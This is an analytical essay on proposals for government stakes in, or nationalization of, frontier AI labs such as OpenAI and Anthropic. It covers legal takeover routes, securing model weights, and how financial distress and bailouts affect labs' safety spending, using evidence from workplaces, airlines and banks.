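David Sacks, who had left his White House post but remained an adviser, attacked Sanders's bill on the day of Trump's June remarks. But he also blamed AI executives for frightening the public and joked that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". His main fear was that the government would use its ownership to control what AI tells people, monitor Americans and deny benefits to those who behave in ways it dislikes.

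Sanders wants the public to have votes because he thinks a few rich executives already have too much power over AI, and that the public needs a way to block decisions that would harm it. His bill has some protection against political control, since the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the commission would have to publish its votes. Even so, it would be dangerous for a bad government to inherit half the votes in every major lab. Sacks's objection is much weaker against a 5% stake without votes, because the government can already put pressure on labs through contracts and by delaying the release of their models, and the shares would add little to that power.

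Some investors told Axios they thought OpenAI's offer was a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a political move to win favor with the administration. That suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI was then waiting for the White House to decide when it could release its most powerful models widely. Investors also have their own money at stake, since OpenAI's existing owners would lose $62.5 billion at the latest valuation if it issued new shares to give the government 5%.

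David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud company io.net, warned that a stake in one lab would act as a government "stamp of approval" and hurt that lab's competitors. Equal stakes in every large lab would mostly answer that objection, but startups too small to be included would still have to compete with companies partly owned by the state.

Other critics concentrate on the size of Sanders's tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would also create an entirely new system of regulation for technology companies. Analysts quoted by The Center Square said the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would usually still tax a lab that moved its legal home overseas if its old shareholders kept most of the company, or if its managers and much of its business stayed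 in the United States. But these rules would not stop founders from starting their next company in London or Toronto, and having to give up half of a successful company is a strong reason to do so.

Some people who want the public to benefit would prefer an ordinary tax. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote, "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others suggested taking a percentage of labs' pre-tax profits or charging for each token, the small unit of text that AI models process.

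The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives the government a claim on the labs' future earnings. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of profits before tax. Raising the tax rate on AI labs by four percentage points would therefore bring in about as much in the long run. Labs could not dilute the government's tax claim by issuing shares, and the government would not have to manage or vote a stake.

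A profits tax raises nothing while labs lose money, and companies can shift some profits abroad. Shares have value as soon as the public receives them, and the government could sell them long before a lab made a profit. But that advantage depends on the government being willing to sell, and Sanders wants it to keep the shares because his commission would need them to vote.

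## Taking a failed lab into public ownership

A government that wanted to own a whole lab could wait until investors had given up on it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) argues that the US should do this. Bruce Schneier is a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator who proposed the 50% tax.

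They would split each company in two. The research and product teams would become something like the national laboratories, the publicly funded institutes that do much of the government's nuclear and energy research, and Congress would oversee them. The computing side would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and strict rules on fees. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute", and researchers' pay would be in line with civil service pay.

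In return, Schneier and Sanders expect models that are open to inspection, carry no advertising and are trained only on properly licensed data. They also expect less waste, because public labs would not repeat each other's training runs to impress investors. They point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, though these have only a small fraction of a frontier lab's budget.

*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (June 2026) raises a concern about the government owning part of a healthy lab. It argues that companies give up shares because they expect to get more back through policies that protect the government's investment. Buying a failed lab outright would avoid that problem, because no private shareholders would be left to benefit.

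The free-market case against public ownership is that AI develops best through competition and many separate experiments. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* makes this argument against both full ownership and government stakes. The argument is good while several labs are competing, but weaker once investors will no longer fund the experiments.

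A lab can be useful to the public and still go bankrupt. Suppose a model costs $30 billion to train and is worth $100 billion more to its customers than it costs to run. A competitor with a similar model forces the price down to the running cost. The customers gain $100 billion, and the lab never recovers its $30 billion. But if only that lab fails, its customers can switch to the competitor and lose very little. Public ownership makes much more sense if every developer is about to stop training new models.

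### Have the markets rejected the labs?

Schneier and Sanders doubt that selling AI models will ever be a lasting source of profit. They argue that models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and that the best ones perform similarly. Customers are learning to use fewer tokens, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind the best.

Anthropic's accounts do not fit this description well. Nolan reported that its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters, but revenue still rose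 by more than $5 billion.

The company's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on financing agreements, mostly because investors' enthusiasm had raised the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

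OpenAI is a better example for Schneier and Sanders. It had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before. Revenue grew by almost 50% from the previous quarter and costs by about 24%. At those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year, but that would require far more revenue in 2027 than the company forecasts, so profits are probably further away.

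Investors were still buying shares in frontier AI labs in November. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their IPO price on the first day (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed 17% above it, even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 (商傳媒, *OpenAI 單季營收衝上百億美元 營業虧損擴大至 109 億*, 2026), but private investors still value it at $1.25 trillion.

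So the markets have not rejected either company, and the failure that the proposal plans for may never happen. The proposal would also be expensive. At third-quarter rates, the two labs together spend about $154 billion a year and take in about $108 billion. The $46 billion gap is nearly a quarter of what Congress spends on research and development, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. In a crash the labs would earn less, but computing would probably be cheaper.

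Schneier and Sanders do not choose a legal route for the takeover. The possible routes differ most in what happens to the lab's debts.

| Route | New law needed | The lab's debts | What shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the assets in Chapter 11 | Only to pay for the purchase | Stay with the old company, except those the buyer chooses to take on | Nothing, unless creditors get all their money |
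| Conservatorship | Yes | The lab still owes them, probably with public help | They keep their shares, which may be worth little |
| Seizing the shares | Almost certainly | The lab still owes them, under its new owner | The shares' market value |
| Seizing the assets | Almost certainly | Stay with the old company | Whatever is left of the compensation after creditors |

### Buying a lab out of bankruptcy

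When a company files for Chapter 11, its creditors must stop trying to collect what it owes them. The company usually takes out a new loan, which it must repay before most older debts, and can then auction its assets. If the judge approves the sale, the buyer takes the assets "free and clear" of most old claims, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. The old company keeps the debts and divides the proceeds among its creditors.

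The company can also cancel contracts that cost more than they are worth, which would matter a great deal to a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. The cloud providers could claim damages, but only as unsecured creditors. Suppose a lab owes $20 billion to secured lenders and $180 billion to unsecured creditors, and a government-owned company buys its assets for $50 billion. The secured lenders get their $20 billion, the unsecured creditors share the remaining $30 billion, or about 17 cents per dollar claimed, and the shareholders get nothing.

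This is how the US government came to own most of General Motors. The Treasury had already lent the carmaker money from the bank rescue fund when GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. A new company backed by the Treasury offered to buy the good factories and brands, largely by canceling debts that GM owed the government. The judge approved the sale on July 5, and it closed five days later.

The Treasury owned 60.8% of the new GM. A health care trust for retired workers got 17.5%, the governments of Canada and Ontario got 11.7%, and the old company's creditors got 10% plus warrants. The old shareholders got nothing. Some bondholders objected that the sale favored the workers' trust over them, but no one else had offered to buy the company or lend it enough to survive.

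The Treasury put a total of about $49.5 billion into GM, which kept making cars throughout the bailout. By the time the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, it had recovered about $39 billion, a loss of roughly $10.5 billion. A later write-off raised the loss to $11.2 billion.

Chapter 11 best fits what Schneier and Sanders want, because it can leave shareholders with nothing without breaking any promise to compensate them. But even if a lab's bankruptcy took only 40 days, as GM's did, computing would cost about $7.7 billion at the rate of Anthropic's payments for the next year. Private lenders might not provide that money. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, warns that companies may struggle to borrow against AI assets when their ownership is uncertain. If private lenders didn't provide the money, the government would have to lend it before knowing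 whether it could buy the lab, and Congress would have to approve both the loan and the purchase.

### Rolls-Royce, 1971

Rolls-Royce failed because of the cost of developing a new product, so it resembles a frontier lab more closely than GM does. In 1968 it agreed to supply Lockheed with a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price. It expected to spend about £65 million on development, but by late 1970 the estimate had risen to about £170 million, and it could not charge Lockheed the difference.

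Edward Heath's Conservative government had said it would not support "lame ducks", but in November 1970 it offered Rolls-Royce another £42 million, on condition that independent accountants checked the figures. The company soon concluded that this would not be enough. On February 4, 1971, it went into receivership, in which an outside accountant takes charge of a company to recover money for its creditors.

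Rolls-Royce also made engines for the Royal Air Force and reactors for nuclear submarines. Within two weeks, Parliament passed a law letting the government buy the parts of the business that mattered for defense and aviation. A new state-owned company took them over from the receiver that May. The receiver kept the car business and later sold it to private investors.

The new company had not signed the Lockheed contract, so it did not have to honor it. Lockheed needed the engines and agreed to pay more for them. If the government had instead lent the old company enough to carry on, taxpayers would have paid for that company's mistake in pricing the engine. A government that bought a lab's assets would have the same advantage over cloud providers, who would have to accept lower payments or leave their data centers idle.

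The British government owned Rolls-Royce for 16 years and sold it in 1987 for about £1.4 billion, after putting in a good deal more public money. The engines the company sells to airlines today descend from the RB211. The rescue succeeded, but engine designs stay useful for decades, and few other British employers needed Rolls-Royce's engineers. A lab's models may be out of date within a year, and competitors could offer its researchers jobs almost immediately.

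### Conservatorship

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are private companies, created by Congress, that buy mortgages from banks and guarantee them. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of all American mortgages, and they were running out of capital. That July, Congress passed a law that allowed the Treasury to invest in them and created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, with broad powers to take control of them. The agency put both into conservatorship in early September.

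The agency took over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised up to $100 billion for each company, a limit it later raised, and received warrants for 79.9% of the ordinary shares. The companies drew about $191 billion and have since paid the Treasury more than $300 billion in dividends. Shareholders sued for years over those payments, with little success. Conservatorship was meant to be temporary, but both companies were still in it 17 years later.

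No comparable law appears to exist for AI labs. Congress's 2010 procedure for winding up large financial companies would not cover a lab either, because a lab earns its money by selling AI rather than financial services. The housing regulator's predecessor had also supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years, whereas no federal agency knows a lab's finances and models that well.

Conservatorship would be the best route for security because officials could take control of the model weights overnight without showing them to any bidder. But it would be expensive if the lab were insolvent. Treasury money allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep paying their lenders in full, and a lab in conservatorship would likewise still owe its cloud providers everything it had promised them.

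A law modeled on the rules for bank failures could avoid this. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can move its healthy business into a temporary "bridge bank" and leave many of its debts behind. Congress could let an agency do the same with a lab's weights, staff and essential customers, and auction the business a few months later. But Congress would have to pass the law before a crisis.

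### Seizure, and what the government would have to pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had no power to take the mills without authority from Congress. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it, which weakened Truman's case.

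A president who ordered a lab seized would face the same objection. "How government control could change the risks of frontier AI" discusses the Defense Production Act, which might offer some authority for a seizure. Even if Congress approved, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners just compensation.

Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It does not depend on what investors paid or on how badly the government wants the property. Someone who bought shares in a lab at a $1 trillion valuation would have no right to that price after a crash.

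To value a listed company, a court would probably start from the share price just before the seizure became known. If that price valued a failing lab at $60 billion, the owners might argue that the lab was worth more because investors were panicking. The government might argue that it was worth less because the price reflected hopes of a bailout.

If the court did not trust the share price, it could estimate the lab's value from forecasts. Suppose the lab has a 25% chance of recovering and being worth $400 billion to its shareholders in five years, and will otherwise be worth nothing to them. The average outcome is $100 billion. Investors who want a 15% annual return for this risk would pay about $50 billion today. They would pay about $20 billion if the chance of recovery were 10%, and about $80 billion if it were 40%. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree by that much, because the estimate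 depends on the same unknown growth rate that makes it hard to tell whether a lab is illiquid or insolvent.

The shares might also be worth nothing. If the lab would have run out of cash within weeks and no private investor would help, the government could argue that its owners had lost nothing. The trial court took that view of AIG's shareholders.

The price also depends on whether the government takes the shares or the assets. If the assets are worth $150 billion and the lab owes $200 billion, taking the assets would cost $150 billion, and all of it would go to creditors. Taking the shares might cost very little, but the government would then own a company that owed $50 billion more than its assets were worth.

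Porcaro describes how the government could take control of a lab more cheaply by seizing only the shares that carry control. In a company with 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, it could seize all of them for $200 million or a bare majority for $102 million. At Anthropic, it might need only two shares, the founders' and the trust's, which carry most of the control and no claim on profits. Porcaro thinks compensation for these could be far below the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation, though a court might be skeptical of the approach.

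The two shares would be much less useful if Anthropic were failing, because they would give the government control of the company but no cash to pay its bills. Seizing a lab makes more sense when it is healthy but refuses to cooperate than when it needs a rescue.

### What the state would own

The government would mainly be buying the model weights, which are easy to copy and move. But labs license some of their training data, and those licenses may end when the lab becomes insolvent. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) points out that no court has decided whether a model becomes unusable when the license for its training data ends. A bankruptcy sale might protect the buyer from claims over what the old lab did, but it would not protect the buyer from claims over new infringements from running the model.

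A government buyer would face less risk from copyright claims than a private one. If the United States or a company it owns or controls infringes a copyright, federal law lets the copyright owner sue only the United States, and only for money. Because no court could order it to stop, a publicly owned lab could keep its models running during the lawsuits, and taxpayers would pay if the government lost. But using those models would conflict with Schneier and Sanders's proposal that public models learn only from licensed data. To follow that proposal, the state would have to train new ones.

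The lab's code might have weak legal protection. Labs use AI heavily for programming, and Morgan Lewis explains that copyright may not cover material that AI produced without enough human authorship. Trade secret law could still protect the code, but only while it stayed secret.

The lab would also have records of its customers' conversations, staff messages and people's ratings of model answers. Spencer Fane says developers looking for training material might pay a great deal for such records. But privacy law limits what a buyer can do with them. If a sale would break the lab's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman can report the risks to the judge but can't block the sale. Many people who talked to a private company's chatbot would object to the government having their conversations.

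The biggest gap in what the state bought would be computing capacity. Labs rent most of their data centers from other companies, so buying OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government few machines to turn into a public utility. It would have to buy data centers separately or take over the labs' rental contracts. Spencer Fane ranks those contracts just behind the data in value, which is probably right when computing is scarce. In a slump, many of the contracts would cost more than the going rate, and the government would want to replace them.

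A failed lab could also lose software and patent licenses. A bankrupt company can normally keep its useful contracts and pass them on to a buyer, but many of these licenses are an exception. Courts in several regions, including those covering Delaware and California, do not let a bankrupt company keep such a license without the licensor's consent, even if the company does not plan to sell the license. Morgan Lewis notes that courts covering Texas are more lenient. Anthropic is a Delaware company based in San Francisco, so it might want to find grounds to file in Texas.

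Lawyers have hardly any AI bankruptcy cases to draw on. The best-known so far, Builder.ai in 2025, was mostly about whether the company had exaggerated its AI. Chafetz and colleagues exclude companies that both develop and sell their own models, as frontier labs do. Such a lab would at least own its main product, unlike the companies they discuss, which depend on someone else's model.

### Selling the weights without losing them

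A company in Chapter 11 has a duty to get as much as it can for its creditors, so it normally invites many bidders and lets them inspect its assets. If those assets include model weights, each inspection gives someone a chance to steal them.

Selling the weights more than once might also raise the most money. Suppose one buyer would pay $20 billion to be the only owner, while eight would pay $4 billion each for a copy. Creditors would prefer the eight sales, which would raise $32 billion. Eight organizations would then be guarding a dangerous model, and a thief would need to get past only the one with the weakest security.

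Until a failed lab is sold, its creditors share the public's interest in keeping the model weights secure, because a leak would destroy most of the value of what they have to sell. Once they have been paid, they have no reason to care whether the buyer protects the weights. A bankrupt lab may also lose its security staff early, since they can easily find work elsewhere.

The seller can take a lower bid if a judge agrees that it is better overall, for example because it is more likely to go through. If a foreign company bids $40 billion but there is a 50% chance that the president will block the purchase on national security grounds, the bid is worth about $20 billion to creditors, less the cost of waiting. A government bid of $25 billion would be better for them. An American buyer with poor security would not face a comparable national security review, so the judge would have less reason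 to reject its bid.

Better procedures could avoid some of the danger. Bidders could test the model through a supervised connection without receiving a copy, and the judge could seal technical documents. If the government were lending the lab money to stay open, it could require the lab to spend some of that money on security. The government could also make the first offer, set a minimum price and ask the judge to admit only bidders that met a security standard. Each of these steps would probably reduce the number of bids, and creditors would object if they thought the government was keeping competitors out to get the lab cheaply.

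### Keeping the researchers

Buying a failed lab does not oblige its researchers to stay. A former frontier lab engineer writing as jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that labs have no fixed recipe for a good model, that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and falling behind, and that much of what they know is not written down. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich. Money alone does not rebuild a good team. Meta hired stars from other labs for tens of millions of dollars each but had still not caught up when jhallard was writing in 2026.

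In jhallard's scenario, the government puts pressure on a successful lab, its researchers leave, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The government would find it easier to keep staff at a failed lab. They would already have lost most of the value of their shares, competitors might have stopped hiring, and a public owner could be the only employer still offering large amounts of computing power. Some might also prefer public work, and Schneier and Sanders appeal to them by describing their plan as a return to the labs' original mission.

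Civil-service pay would still be a mistake. The ordinary federal scale tops out at a little under $200,000 a year, which leading researchers can earn in days or weeks. Paying a public lab's 500 most important researchers $5 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than 4% of Anthropic's computing bill for the next 12 months. Refusing to pay that would save very little and could drive away the researchers, who are the most valuable part of the lab. Voters might reasonably dislike making millionaires with public money, so bonuses that depend on staying for several years would be easier to defend than high salaries from the first day.

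A public AI lab could pay its researchers more than the federal pay scale allows if a contractor ran the lab and employed them. Contractors already run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories this way. Schneier and Sanders would have to give up part of their plan to adopt this arrangement.

The problem may also shrink with time. Labs are trying to automate research, and jhallard thinks this could shift power from researchers to a few executives, whom governments can control much more easily. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people can collapse under pressure, but one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government could then get most of the lab by buying its model weights and computing capacity.

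### Nonprofit control and public-benefit duties

OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures that are supposed to put a mission ahead of profit. Porcaro notes that a nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI's shares and appoints the company's whole board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its work affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies with such duties should be willing to become publicly owned, though they doubt the duties have much influence now.

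These structures would matter most before a bankruptcy. Directors with a public purpose could write a plan for securing the weights and approach the government while the lab still had several months of cash. Shareholders would find it harder to sue them for accepting a lower price. But directors can read "responsible development" as a reason to keep the lab independent, especially if they distrust the administration in power. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. A sale that the trustees wanted would therefore probably need the founders' support.

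In Chapter 11, the court would have to weigh Anthropic's mission against the creditors' claims. A judge might let the directors choose a slightly lower bid from a more careful buyer, but creditors owed tens of billions of dollars would fight a large discount. No court seems to have decided how large a discount a public benefit corporation can accept for the sake of its mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated safety commitments when OpenAI restructured in 2025, could also ask the judge to hear them.

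An asset sale would also not carry over the old safeguards. The founders' special share and the trust's right to choose directors apply to Anthropic the company, which would have nothing left to run after the sale. The same would be true of the nonprofit's power over OpenAI's board. A new public owner would operate under whatever charter Congress wrote, which could provide for independent trustees or leave every decision to the president's appointees.

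## How financial distress and rescue affect spending on safety

A lab that is short of money could become less careful long before it filed for bankruptcy. Testing a model, guarding its weights and delaying a release all cost money now, while the benefit is mostly a lower chance of an accident later. A rescue would relieve the shortage, but owners who expect one may worry less about losses. The overall effect depends on how much the owners would lose in an accident and how much of that loss the rescue would cover.

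### When owners would rather wait

Suppose a lab has a new model that needs more testing. Delaying the release would cost the lab $10 billion. Releasing it now carries a 5% chance of an accident that would destroy the lab and do $1 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm to others is $50 billion, so the lab ought to wait. But owners who care only about money will compare the cost of waiting with 5% of what they would lose in an accident. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

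| The lab's situation | Owners' loss in an accident | Expected loss from releasing | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, worth 300 | 300 | 15 | 10 | Wait |
| Distressed, worth 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | Release |
| Worth 300, with a rescue expected to preserve 80% of that | 60 | 3 | 10 | Release |
| Worth 300, but bankrupt if it waits | 300 | 15 | 300 | Release |
| Worth 300, with a competitor about to release | 300 | 15 | 20 | Release |

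The distressed lab takes the risk because its owners have little left to lose. The lab that expects a rescue takes it, even though its owners have a lot to lose, because they think the government would cover most of their losses.

The fourth lab has a valuable business but is illiquid, and it needs the new model to raise more cash from investors. An emergency loan would make this lab safer, because the cost of waiting would fall back to about $10 billion. A loan would improve safety much less at the distressed lab, whose owners would still have only $50 billion at stake.

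Real owners and their employees care about more than money. The people who make the decisions may also have less money at stake than other investors. At Anthropic, for instance, the share that gives the founders a majority of votes carries no claim on profits. The earlier example is therefore a better guide to the direction of financial pressure than to what a particular lab would do.

### Whom a rescue should protect

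The owners of the $300 billion lab will wait only if an accident would cost them more than $200 billion, so a rescue that preserves more than a third of their value changes their decision. Even an uncertain rescue can lead them to release. If they see an even chance of keeping 80% of their value, an accident would cost them $180 billion on average, so they release at an expected loss of $9 billion.

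A rescue before an accident can instead make a lab's owners more careful. If it raised the distressed lab's value from $50 billion to $300 billion, they would have more to lose from an accident, as long as they did not expect a second rescue after one. A government would therefore want to help a lab through a funding shortage but let its owners bear the losses from recklessness. It would be hard to promise this credibly, for the same reasons that any refusal to rescue is hard to believe.

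Protecting lenders can also make a lab less careful. Suppose the lab's business is worth $300 billion but it owes $250 billion. The owners have only $50 billion at stake and want to release. The lenders expect to lose 5% of $250 billion, or $12.5 billion, so they would gain by paying the lab the full $10 billion to wait. If the government guarantees the loans, taxpayers take on that expected loss. The lenders no longer have that reason to object, so officials would have to demand the delay themselves.

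The government can protect customers and accident victims with much less risk of making a lab's owners less careful. Keeping a hospital's AI service running gives the lab's shareholders nothing. Paying victims for harm the lab could never have afforded to cover does not make the owners less careful either, because they would not have paid for that harm anyway.

Wiping out the owners in a rescue can also encourage risk-taking beforehand. Owners who know they will be left with nothing have no financial reason to be careful in the months before the rescue, and a risky release might make it unnecessary. A government that planned to be hard on shareholders would need to supervise the lab's releases as soon as the lab was in trouble, or let the owners keep a small stake that they would lose after an accident.

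### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

Making the lab legally responsible for the whole $1 trillion would not change any decision in the table. A company can't pay more than it has, and in the example the accident has already destroyed the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The legal scholar Ben Gil Friedman argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that this is one reason frontier labs spend too little on safety.

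Friedman compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is ten times the damage from Katrina but less than a tenth of the cost of the pandemic. The lab might be unable to cover even Katrina-scale damage after an accident, since its shares would fall just as the claims arrived. A distressed lab worth $60 billion could pay less than half of those claims.

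Friedman proposes that the other frontier labs pay whatever the responsible lab cannot, with riskier labs paying more. He models this on the state guaranty funds for insurers. If four other labs shared the $1 trillion equally, each would expect to lose $12.5 billion from a competitor's early release, or $50 billion in total. They would therefore have good reason to press for a delay that costs only $10 billion.

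The plan would work worst in an industry-wide slump. If each of the four labs were worth only $50 billion, together they could pay at most a fifth of the bill, and paying that much would bankrupt them all. They would also have no spare money to inspect each other.

Friedman suggests limiting moral hazard by having the other labs pay only after the responsible lab has run out of money. But he would consider exceptions, such as for a lab on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. That exception looks dangerous, because almost any frontier lab could claim to be close to one. He also suggests treating the other labs' payments as loans that the responsible lab must repay, which would be a better safeguard if that lab survived.

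### Factories and airlines short of money

The best evidence that financial pressure makes firms less safe comes from ordinary workplaces. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms. These workplaces had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

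Debt might go with injuries for other reasons, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze. Injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt coming due.
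- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell. When oil companies had more cash, injuries fell at their workplaces that did not produce oil.

When a firm gained or lost cash equal to about 15% of its assets, injuries changed by an estimated 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 19 oil companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. But the three events affected mostly different firms, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

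Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. That is at least as true of a lab's safety research. They estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. Firms short of cash seem to cut safety even though they bear some of the cost of injuries. A lab would have less reason to protect strangers its model might hurt.

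An older study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. But its sample was small, and it counted violations, which inspectors may miss, instead of injuries. The more recent *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports the link between financial pressure and injuries. It found that workplaces became less safe after firms broke the terms of their loans and their lenders pressed them to cut costs.

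That finding weakens the case for relying on lenders to keep a lab careful. Lenders have a strong reason to prevent an accident that would destroy the borrower, but a worker's injury rarely threatens repayment of their loan. A lab's lenders might insist on protecting the valuable model weights and still cut research into dangers that are years away.

Airlines are closer to frontier labs, since their accidents are rare and kill customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At early 1980s rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but it became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record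 in other years, so the link is probably not due to a few badly run airlines.

The link was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. This may be because federal inspectors watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety when money was short. Frontier labs are very large, but no agency inspects them the way airline inspectors check planes and maintenance records, so they may have as much freedom to cut safety as the smaller airlines did.

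A later study by Madsen, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when profits were far above or far below their goal. Each 10% departure from the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen does not think managers consciously trade safety for profit, but they may be tempted to save a little more when an airline has nearly reached its target.

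Madsen's results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that poorer firms are more dangerous. They suggest watching a lab closely when it has nearly met a forecast it gave investors or is about to raise money, even if it is not near bankruptcy.

### What banks did when governments protected them

Most of the evidence on moral hazard comes from banks because governments have rescued so many of them. In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury invested $205 billion in banks through the largest program of TARP, the bank bailout. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks that the government approved for this money with similar banks that it turned down.

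Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than banks the government turned down, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also moved money from safe securities into risky ones. Their capital, which absorbs losses, rose by 13.6% relative to their assets, so they looked safer by the measure regulators watched most closely. But their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. The published version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014), reached the same conclusion.

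Some banks were approved for bailout money but never took it, and their risk-taking rose about as much as at banks that did. This suggests that the banks were responding more to a sign that the government would protect them than to the cash or its conditions. The Treasury did not choose banks at random, so it may have approved some that would have become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this in several ways and got similar results.

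A rescued lab could look safer in the same misleading way. If officials judged it by a few published tests, it could do well on those while cutting work that is harder to measure, such as looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Research on ordinary times found a different effect on the protected banks themselves. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) used credit ratings to estimate the chance of a rescue for each of more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries in 2003. Banks more likely to be rescued took no more risk than others, unless the state owned them. But banks took more risk if their competitors were protected. If protected competitors' share of the market rose from 30% to 40%, a bank's problem loans rose by 0.56% of its assets, compared with an average of 2.82%. The version published in 2011 reached the same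 conclusions.

Gropp and colleagues' explanation is that a guarantee has two effects on the bank that receives it. Its lenders watch it less closely, which encourages risk. But it can also borrow more cheaply, so it earns more and has more to lose by failing. Its competitors have to match its prices without the cheap credit, so their future profits shrink and they have less reason to be careful.

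The same thing could happen among AI labs. Suppose a guarantee let one lab cut its prices, and a competitor's value fell from $300 billion to $150 billion. The competitor's owners would then expect to lose $7.5 billion from an early release instead of $15 billion, and they would no longer delay the release. A government that rescued one lab would therefore need to check how the rescue affected safety at the others.

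The two bank studies probably differ because they cover different situations. Healthy banks in 2003 had years of profits to protect, whereas many banks in 2008 did not, and approval for help during a crisis strongly hinted that more would follow. A failing lab would be more like the banks of 2008.

Other research finds moral hazard at protected banks. Esade's *Risky business* describes a study by Del Viva and colleagues covering 1980 to 2014, which concludes that bailouts encouraged the rescued banks to take risks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* looks at German savings banks, which lost their public guarantees because of a legal ruling rather than a crisis. The banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. Local governments controlled most of these banks, so the result fits the exception that Gropp and colleagues found for state-owned banks.

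### British Energy, a failing company with nuclear reactors

The British government rescued British Energy between 2002 and 2005, partly because it feared for nuclear safety. The company, which the government had privatized in 1996, ran eight nuclear power stations that supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. It was supposed to pay for its used fuel and for eventually dismantling the plants, but then electricity prices fell.

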